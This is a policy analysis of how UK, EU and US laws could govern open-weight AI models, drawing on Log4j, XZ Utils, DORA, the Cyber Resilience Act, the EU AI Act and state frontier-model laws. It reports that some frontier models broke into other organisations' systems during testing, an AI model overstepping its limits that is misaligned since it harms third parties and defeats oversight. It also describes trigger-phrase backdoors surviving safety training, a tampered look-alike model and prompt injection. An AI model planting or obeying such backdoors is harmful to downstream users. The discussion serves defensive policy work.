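### Critical suppliers and the new AI clause

Size limits miss small companies that matter. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, acknowledged in committee that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and said that the power to name "critical suppliers" would bring in smaller firms (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

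Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator can name a company a critical supplier if it supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting the regulated service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, objected in evidence to Parliament that a regulator could name a critical supplier without any baseline duties applying to that supplier.

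Ministers have since moved towards covering AI more directly. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the Bill should address AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. One idea was to have organisations report near misses, which would go further than the American proposal, where reporting requires actual jeopardy.

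Within days the government had tabled a new clause. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it gives ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make developers test their models and punish those who refuse. She objects that it came at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Further rules could lengthen such delays for hosted models, although British users can usually download published weights on the day they appear.

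Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used a model built on open weights, both the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier. That seems right for a developer with a support contract, but doubtful for one that only posted the model for download, at least under the test in the original Bill. Such a developer arguably supplies nothing *directly* to the energy company, and an attack on its systems would disrupt the company only if it had corrupted the model before the company downloaded it. The new clause might give ministers another route that avoids these questions.

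### How the EU picks critical technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to the financial sector since January 2025. Any outside company that provides banks, insurers or investment firms with cloud computing, software, data analytics or network services is a technology supplier under the Act. Only those named critical come under direct EU oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, choose them on four criteria:

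- **Systemic effect.** How badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number and total assets of its customers.
- **Importance of the customers.** Whether they include banks or other institutions whose own failure would spread.
- **Reliance.** How far customers depend on the supplier for critical or important functions, including indirectly, through subcontractors.
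- **Substitutability.** Whether real alternatives exist, and how costly, slow or risky it would be to move data and work to one of them.

The European Supervisory Authorities began with the registers in which financial companies record their contracts for technology services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the first list, of nineteen providers, on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Others on the list operate data centres or, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes, supply technology made specifically for financial companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes services ranging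 from processing transactions and hosting customer data to providing market intelligence.

None of the nineteen is mainly a developer of AI models, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run open-weight models for their cloud customers. The EU therefore already supervises some of the largest inference providers, although it has not designated AI.

### What an overseer can do

Each critical supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, open investigations, inspect premises and issue recommendations, for example on security or the use of subcontractors.

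If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in all, or half a percent of a year's turnover. The maximum British fine for a serious breach would be eight times that total.

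The EU can penalise a supplier for failing to cooperate, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation or explain why not. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This order applies to the customer, which a supervisor can always find. The same approach could work for a bank that used the example model, since the supervisor would not need to trace any other copy.

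### The example release under the supplier tests

Suppose the water utility in the example release were British and several of the ten inference providers sold to European banks. The table applies the main questions from the two regimes to this case. Its answers are inferences, because no regulator has considered one like it.

| Question | Inference provider | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a service that could stop? | Yes, customers get no answers until it recovers or they switch | No, downloaded copies keep working |
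| Is there a supply relationship? | Yes, customers have accounts and contracts | Usually only a licence |
| Could users replace it? | Often quickly, because other providers run the same model | Another copy is easy to find, but a different model needs fresh testing |
| What could an inspector examine? | Servers, staff, logs and backup plans | The developer's training process and records |

The inference provider could be regulated in Britain without being designated a critical supplier. The 2018 regulations cover cloud computing services above a certain size, and selling access to a model on shared computers arguably counts as one, though the law does not settle the point. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records an amendment by Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would have added "an AI product or service" to the definition of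 a relevant digital service. The amendment was meant to find out whether the definition already included generative AI models.

The company that built the example model into the utility's software is the clearest candidate for critical supplier. It deals directly with the utility, and a fault in its product could affect the water supply. If the software sent each request to an inference provider, that provider would supply the utility only indirectly, and the word "directly" might exclude it.

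Under supervision, an inference provider could usefully plan for outages, report attacks, replace a flawed model for all its customers and tell them what had happened. Unlike the developer, it knows who its customers are. But they would need to be able to tell whether a warning was genuine. A survey of 1,000 British adults for Exclaimer, which sells email software, found that 46% had at some point doubted whether a message was real. A criminal could imitate a provider's notice and direct customers to a doctored replacement model, so the notice should point to files that the developer has signed.

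### Does easy switching weaken the case?

DORA treats a supplier as more critical when customers cannot replace it. A company that builds its product on a closed model depends on the owner's prices, rules and survival. By contrast, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues, no vendor can withdraw open weights from a government that has a copy. Grogan wrote shortly after the US government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. He overstates how close open models are to the frontier, but his point about withdrawal holds if the older or weaker model is good enough for the job.

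The ten inference providers in the example all run the same weights, so a customer who loses one can send its requests to another. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, any two are down together for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, about half a minute a year. These figures would make it hard to call any one of the ten critical. A provider with exclusive rights to a closed model would have a much weaker case against designation.

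The calculation leaves out spare capacity. If the largest provider carried 60% of the traffic and failed, the other nine would have to handle two and a half times their usual load. They might not have enough chips, and banks would compete with everyone else for the capacity that was available.

Several of the ten providers probably rent computers from the same few cloud companies, so a strike like those in the Gulf could stop them together. DORA accounts for this by counting reliance through subcontractors. Easy switching therefore weakens the case for designating an individual provider, but does little to weaken the case for designating the cloud company it rents from.

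### When every provider runs the same flaw

Switching providers does not help if an intruder has planted a trigger phrase in the weights, because every provider runs the same weights. The half-minute in the calculation would then be irrelevant, and the warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation about dependence on a few foundation models would apply to the ten providers as well.

The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at organisations as different as airlines, banks and hospitals. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand. The comparison is imperfect because CrowdStrike's update reached its customers almost at once, whereas companies adopt an open-weight model at different times and may run different versions.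 An attacker would also have to get the trigger phrase to each victim. However, many holders of an open-weight model have no supplier to tell them what to do, as CrowdStrike could.

Neither regime is designed to measure this risk. In Britain, Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) describes a committee-stage amendment to limit how many customers in one sector a single managed service provider could serve. Ten providers could each stay below such a limit while running the same model for most of the sector. The EU's registers have a similar gap because they record contracts for technology services, and a bank that downloads weights for free has probably signed no contract for them.

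Supervisors could close part of the gap by requiring banks to record which underlying model each service uses. They could then see when a large share of the sector relied on one set of weights, even if banks bought access from many companies. This seems more useful than declaring one of the ten providers critical, and it might only require changing the register.

The risk is also a reason to prefer Britain's way of choosing companies. Under DORA, regulators designate suppliers one at a time, so ten replaceable providers could all escape designation. Britain would regulate every data centre and managed service provider above a certain size, however easily customers could replace it. If regulators treated inference providers the same way, they could require all ten to remove a flawed model at once. Providers below the size limit would still be exempt unless a regulator designated them individually.

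Customers who run the weights on their own computers would remain outside any such arrangement. A bank that does this has no outside supplier for the model, so a supervisor would have to ask the bank itself which model it runs, who tested it, and how long the bank could manage without the model.

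## Open-source software: duties for code that anyone can copy

Open-source software is the closest precedent for freely distributed weights. Developers publish the source code and let anyone run, change and share it. They can't recall copies and usually don't know who uses them. Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on such code, and emergencies in 2021 and 2024 led governments to ask who should be responsible for it.

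### Log4j and XZ Utils

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to record events. In 2013 its developers added a feature that let a log entry trigger a lookup on another computer. An attacker who got a program to log a specially written piece of text, perhaps by typing it into a login box, could then make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw remained in the publicly available code for eight years. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba, reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the project. The flaw became public on 9 December, and attackers were soon scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.

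US officials estimated that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. A handful of volunteers had to fix it. They released a fix within about two weeks of the report, but it was incomplete, and they issued three more by the end of December. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to act but could only urge everyone else to do so. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

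The second case was a deliberate attack on XZ Utils, a small compression tool included in most versions of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work, while other accounts pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

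Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. Some test versions of Linux already contained the backdoor, but the main stable versions did not, and distributors went back to an older release within days. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

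No law made anyone responsible for either component. Open-source licences normally disclaim all liability, and the companies that built Log4j into their products had whatever duties their own contracts and regulators imposed.

### Roadmaps, a failed bill and public money

In September 2023, CISA published an open-source security roadmap that identified two main dangers, flaws in widely used code and attacks on the places that distribute it. These closely match the two cases. The roadmap committed CISA to working with open-source communities, learning which components the government and critical infrastructure rely on, reducing the risk to federal agencies and helping to strengthen the wider ecosystem, but it placed no obligations on the volunteers.

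The Securing Open Source Software Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced in 2022, would not have imposed duties on open-source developers. It would have required CISA to develop a method for assessing the open-source components that federal agencies use, and to study whether critical infrastructure operators could adopt the method voluntarily. Peters reintroduced the bill in 2023 with Senator Josh Hawley. A committee approved it, but it never became law.

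Germany chose to pay for maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which began work in 2022 and is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. By the end of 2024, it had put more than €23 million into about sixty projects, including Log4j. The EU now plans something similar. An annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* refers to a list of critical dependencies and an Open Source Maintenance Instrument, and one measure of success is the share of listed dependencies that receive support. This kind of designation would be unusually welcome because it would bring projects money.

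Public money could also help with open-weight models, but it would achieve less. A paid Log4j maintainer can find and repair a flaw, whereas an outside expert paid to maintain someone else's model could test it and warn people about it, but could seldom repair it properly without the original training data.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes furthest in imposing legal duties. It regulates products, so its duties apply whether or not a company or sector has been designated as critical. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and applies in full from 11 December 2027.

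Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under its own name. A manufacturer must assess and document the product's security risks, and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. According to the law firm CMS, breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

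Free software falls outside the Act unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, open-source developers feared that this phrase would bring them under it. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, concludes that the final text and the Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026 spare individual contributors and projects that earn no money. As Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains, a donation link or a separate offer of paid support does not by itself make free software commercial. Charging for the software does, and using it to make money from other products or services may. Merely storing open-source files on a website does not count as putting them on the market.

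The law instead places responsibility on companies that sell products containing the software. A manufacturer that builds a free component into its product must check it with due care, for instance by reviewing its update history, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. If it finds a flaw, it must fix its own product, tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Under these rules, companies that sold products containing Log4j would have had to repair them, regardless of what Log4j's volunteer maintainers did.

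### The open-source software steward

The Act creates a role between the manufacturer and the unregulated volunteer, called the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives lasting support to particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Commission's March 2026 draft guidance gave hosting collaboration platforms, maintaining governance and steering development as examples of such support.

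A steward has three duties:

- **Policy.** It must document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting, as set out in Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*.
- **Cooperation.** It must work with the authorities, at their request, to reduce the risks that the software poses.
- **Reporting.** It must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development.

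Stewards may not put the EU's CE conformity mark on the software, because they have not met a manufacturer's obligations. They face no administrative fines, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The Apache Software Foundation would probably be the steward of Log4j. XZ Utils would probably not have had one, since Collin was a private individual and only legal persons can be stewards. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that not every project needs a steward, but the category leaves out projects like XZ Utils, which an attacker spent more than two years infiltrating. Companies that sell Linux would have had to examine XZ Utils as a component of their own products, and one of them might have found the backdoor.

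### The clocks that started in September 2026

The reporting duty came into force early, on 11 September 2026, and Fermigier points out that it also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without the owner's permission. It must also report any severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an intrusion that could put malicious code into it.

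| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | Early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information about the flaw and any remedies | Initial assessment and any remedies |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the national team may tell them itself.

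ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers. But ENISA's web page for the platform describes stewards as users "once applicable", which suggests that their reporting duty begins only when the rest of the Act applies, in December 2027.

This EU duty requires the manufacturer to report that an attacker has exploited its product on somebody else's computer, whereas the proposed CIRCIA rule in the United States requires the victim to report damage to its own systems. The difference matters for open weights. Suppose the supplier in the example release sold its water software in Europe, and an attacker used a hidden trigger phrase in the model to interfere with a utility's pumps. The supplier would have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, even if its own network was untouched.

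As under CIRCIA, the developer would have nothing to report if a criminal used a private copy of the model to attack a hospital or someone removed the model's safeguards, because nobody would have exploited the model without the system owner's permission. CMS describes prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or email can make a model leak data from the company that uses it. If an attacker did this to a product on the market, however, its manufacturer could well have an exploited vulnerability to report.

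### Early results

There are no significant published results yet. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live three days after the deadline. ENISA upgraded it on 4 November. ENISA seems not to have published how many reports it has received, and its first required report on trends is not due until September 2028.

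The available evidence concerns preparation. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but it did not conduct the survey. In mid-September Fermigier noted that the EU's Official Journal had not yet published any of the technical standards meant to show manufacturers how to comply. The promised voluntary scheme for attesting the security of free software did not exist either.

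### Whether weights are a product

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". The law firm BCLP reads this broadly, as any code that can be used to give a computer instructions. The developer of an open-weight model could argue, as it might under the American reporting rule, that weights are data and contain no such instructions.

The Act could still cover weights, because it applies to components that companies market separately, and weights determine nearly everything a model-based product does. Article 12 sets out how the Act applies to products that are also high-risk AI systems, so lawmakers plainly expected it to cover AI. But an AI system includes the software around the model, so Article 12 doesn't settle whether the Act covers a file of weights alone. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have decided this. Orrick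 reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

The legal position is much clearer once someone builds the weights into a product. CMS considers any business that does this and markets the result under its own name to be a manufacturer, whichever model it uses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard distinguishes software that runs on the user's side, which the Act covers, from software that the user only reaches remotely. The answers in the table are inferences from applying these rules to the example release, assuming that its users include people in the EU.

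| Party | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Developer that earns nothing from the weights | Outside, or possibly a steward |
| Developer that gives the weights away to win customers for a paid service | Manufacturer, if weights are software |
| Hub that only stores the files | Outside |
| Inference provider that sells remote access | Mostly outside, though NIS2 may cover it as a cloud service |
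| Supplier that sells installable water software containing the model | Manufacturer |
| Hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned version for free | Outside |
| Company that fine-tunes the model inside a product and sells it | Manufacturer of the altered product |

The last row is based on the rule about substantial modification, under which whoever changes a product enough to alter its purpose or its compliance becomes the manufacturer of the new version. CMS regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of such a change. The rule is a sensible way to decide who should be responsible for an altered model, but it only works where someone puts the altered version on the market.

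The first row is marked "possibly" because open-weight models may not fit the steward category. A steward supports free and open-source software, which the Act defines as software whose *source code* is openly shared under a licence that lets everyone use it freely. Most open-weight releases consist of little more than the weights. Some also carry an acceptable-use policy, and Chae and colleagues note that the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licences that discriminate between fields of use. A developer might therefore lose its claim to the lighter category by forbidding people to use its model for weapons. To extend the category to weights, the EU would probably have to rewrite the definition.

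The Act also allows something close to designation. The Commission can list categories of "critical products" and require manufacturers to obtain a security certificate for them. One ground for listing is that essential entities, such as energy companies, depend critically on the category. The Commission could in principle list AI models, but the listing would bind only those who put them on the market. A certificate would cover the model as the manufacturer sold it, and a free copy that someone downloaded and altered would not need one.

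### How weights differ from code

#### Finding a flaw by reading

Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone reads it, and the Log4j flaw went unreported for eight years. Jia Tan hid much of the XZ backdoor in test files that looked like meaningless data, but once Freund knew where to look, he and others could work out what it did. Nobody can reliably do the same with a model's billions of weights, because the tools for studying a model's internal workings are still imperfect. Even after someone finds one phrase that triggers a backdoor in a model, it is hard to be sure there isn't another.

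#### Issuing a fix

Log4j's maintainers could remove the faulty feature, and because the code was public, anyone who distrusted them could have written a similar repair. Distributors dealt with XZ even more simply, by restoring an older version.

Going back to earlier weights helps only if they predate the flaw and still do the job. Otherwise, someone has to train the model again. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training could leave a planted backdoor in place, so brief further training may not be enough. The developer might have to find the poisoned data and repeat a large part of the original training, which outsiders usually can't do. The Act lets a manufacturer support only its latest version, provided that users of older ones can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their systems. A company that had to retest everything it had built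 on the old model could reasonably argue that the second condition had not been met.

#### Delivering it to users

Open-source code is easier to repair after release than open-weight models, but the advantage is smaller than might be expected. Linux distributions and package managers, the tools that install and update software components, can deliver a repair to millions of machines. They couldn't easily reach copies of the logging library Log4j inside other companies' products. In 2024 the software company Sonatype found that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, three years after the fix. These were new downloads, so people or their automated systems were still selecting the faulty code.

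Weights generally have no such update system, so anyone with a private copy has to check back for corrections, as electricity companies must under the grid's patching rule.

#### Tracing altered copies

When the XZ backdoor was discovered, distributors could identify the affected releases by number, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and tell users within hours whether they had one. Programmers can often recognise copied code even in a renamed project, because the text is largely the same. The Act builds on this by requiring manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, a formal list of the components in a product. Authorities may collect these lists to find out which free components Europe depends on.

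A bill of materials could name a model just as easily, and CMS expects that it will. But it would record only what the manufacturer believed it was using, and a checksum can't confirm this for a fine-tuned or compressed copy. Chae and colleagues describe a further problem they call hidden heritage. Developers often train one model on another's answers or let another model judge its output, and they rarely disclose this in any standard form. A model might therefore pick up unwanted behaviour from a model that appears nowhere in its records. Comparing two models' weights can sometimes show that they are related, but only if the investigator has both sets.

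### Malicious files on model hubs

The XZ attack depended on people trusting a well-known source, and attackers can exploit similar trust in model hubs. Some formats for storing models allow a file to run code on the computer that opens it. CMS recounts that security researchers found around 100 models on one of the largest repositories that ran such code, giving attackers remote access. The repository's scanning partner reported about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings. A suspicious finding isn't necessarily an attack, and one model can produce many findings, but researchers have also shown that attackers can get files past the scanners.

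Malicious code of this kind is an ordinary software problem, and ordinary defences work against it. Newer file formats store only the model's weights, so opening the file doesn't run any code. If a manufacturer used an infected model in a product without checking it, the Act's due diligence rule would apply whether or not weights count as software.

Tampering with a model's weights is harder to deal with than malicious code, because scanners that look for such code won't detect it. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false answer to one question, about who first walked on the moon, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the original developer's. The altered model scored almost the same as the genuine one on a standard test. The company did this as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often criminals do the same.

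### The steward as a template

The steward role would be a reasonable starting point for lawmakers who want to place duties on open-weight developers, because it includes only duties an organisation can carry out. In the example release, the developer would document how it protects its training data and its account on the hub, give researchers a way to report hidden flaws, answer the authorities' questions and report attacks on its release systems. A company with 300 staff could manage that. It would not have to answer for 500,000 downloads, since no one could honestly do so.

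The steward role would fit the hub poorly, even though the Act counts hosting as a possible form of support. A steward supports particular projects and keeps them going, while a hub stores hundreds of thousands of models whose makers it may know nothing about. The hub would need its own duties, such as scanning files and removing copies that have been tampered with.

The template would also need to require stewards of model weights to keep the training data, or at least a record of it, along with earlier versions of the model, for a fixed number of years. Others can repair open-source code when a steward's own developers are busy, but probably only the original developer can retrain a model. Keeping this material would be expensive for large models, and some developers would resist because the records could expose them to copyright claims. Without it, though, a steward could promise little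 more than to warn users about vulnerabilities.

Critics can fairly say that this regime is too weak for a dangerous model. A steward can't be fined, and its duties don't stop it from publishing. More importantly, the regime deals with flaws that hurt the people who use the software. The Log4j flaw endangered the organisations that ran the software, so they had good reason to install the fix. A model that can plan cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon endangers people who have never used it, and the person running it doesn't want it corrected. The danger would be the same even if the model's steward had an excellent security policy and reported every incident on time.

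Heavier duties of the same kind wouldn't answer this objection. If Apache had faced enormous fines in 2021, it might have reviewed its code more carefully before publishing, but the fines would not have updated copies of Log4j already in use. They might also have persuaded a small charity to stop hosting free software. For a model whose dangerous abilities are part of how it properly works, the important decision is whether to publish it, and the steward's duties leave that decision to the developer. Any limit on that decision would have to come from laws aimed at AI models.

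## AI laws that already bind developers of open-weight models

The European Union, California and New York already regulate the developers of advanced AI models, including those who publish their weights. These laws address the harm a model might do to people, whereas infrastructure rules protect the infrastructure itself. The AI laws' heaviest duties apply only to models trained with a huge amount of computing, so the 300-person developer in the example release might have fairly few obligations under any of them. The United States has no comparable federal law. The federal government reviews the most advanced models before release if their developers agree, but reportedly excludes open-weight models.

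### What the EU requires of every general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act covers developers who place a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, on the EU market. A download page that Europeans can use presumably counts. The developer must:

1. keep technical documentation and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules;
2. tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
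3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Open-source releases are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform companies that build on it. To qualify under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary is useful because few open releases include their training data, although it is unlikely to reveal a handful of poisoned documents.

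A developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use of the model or by collecting personal data in return for access, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Collecting data only for security purposes is allowed. The developer of the example release could therefore probably ask downloaders for an email address to warn them about flaws, as long as it used the addresses for nothing else.

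### Why the exemption ends at "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with what the Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission, a model may pose such a risk because it is very capable, or because it affects the EU market significantly for other reasons. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, such as multiplications. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, in about 116 days.

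Under Recital 104 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model. This seems right. Publication can fairly replace documentation, because the public already has much of the information, but it is a poor substitute for safety testing, because the developer cannot take the model back if an outsider finds a serious danger after release.

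Above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. For an open-weight model, nearly all the useful testing and risk reduction has to happen before publication. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

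The AI Office can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when its training took less than 10^25 operations. An official quoted by Pinsent Masons cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as proof that frontier abilities can be reached with less computing, and said the threshold should change over time. The Act also lets the Commission consider how many businesses use a model, which comes close to the reasoning behind critical infrastructure. An annex presumes that a model has wide reach if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That measure works for models that require a login, but people who download weights often don't register with anyone.

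Under the EU AI Act, someone who alters another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only after a large amount of further training. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the usual test as more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 for any other. A hobbyist who strips out safeguards uses far less. A company that put the same fine-tuning into a commercial product could still become the manufacturer under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

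### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce risks or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says lawmakers meant the Commission's AI Office to take these steps in order. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with informal talks. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with 300 staff, the €15 million limit is likely to apply.

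At the end of August the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal questions about systemic risk to developers. More than thirty received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). A Commission spokesman threatened model recalls "in extreme cases" after models from leading companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first real test of the EU's AI rules. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

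Those two cases concern closed models. The Commission has not published the full list of companies it questioned, so it may also have written to developers of open-weight models, but there seems to be no public case against any such developer.

A recall would be much less effective for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

The Act's duties may also begin too late for open-weight models. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's article calls this a loophole, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. If the Act does not cover models at that stage, an open-weight developer's full duties begin on the day it publishes its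 model, which is also the day it gives up control.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have passed nearly identical laws. Both define a "frontier model" by training computation and place extra duties on developers with high revenue. The table's sources are AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and, for the Californian penalty, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

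| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training took more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own fine-tuning | Same |
| Threshold for further duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
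| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Neither law exempts open-weight models. Both count making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, which covers publishing the weights. Every frontier developer must post a short report on a model's intended uses and any restrictions when it deploys the model. It must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

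Developers above the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

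Enforcement is limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. New York adds a dedicated office, which developers above the revenue threshold must register with and fund. But its penalty clause mentions only those developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would apparently face no fine.

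Other legislatures have followed this pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely tracks the state laws. The bill would override those laws, but Congress has not passed it.

### Which open-weight developers these laws reach

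Developers now train some strong models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the state laws could miss an open-weight model that is more capable than some they cover. Suppose the developer in the example release has annual revenue of $100 million and serves users in Europe. If training took 5 × 10^24 operations, the developer would need a copyright policy and a training summary under EU law but would have no duties under the state laws. At 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have all the EU's systemic-risk duties but still none under the state laws. At 2 × 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer in California, and in New York if the model were in use there, but the state laws would not require a safety framework because its revenue is too low.

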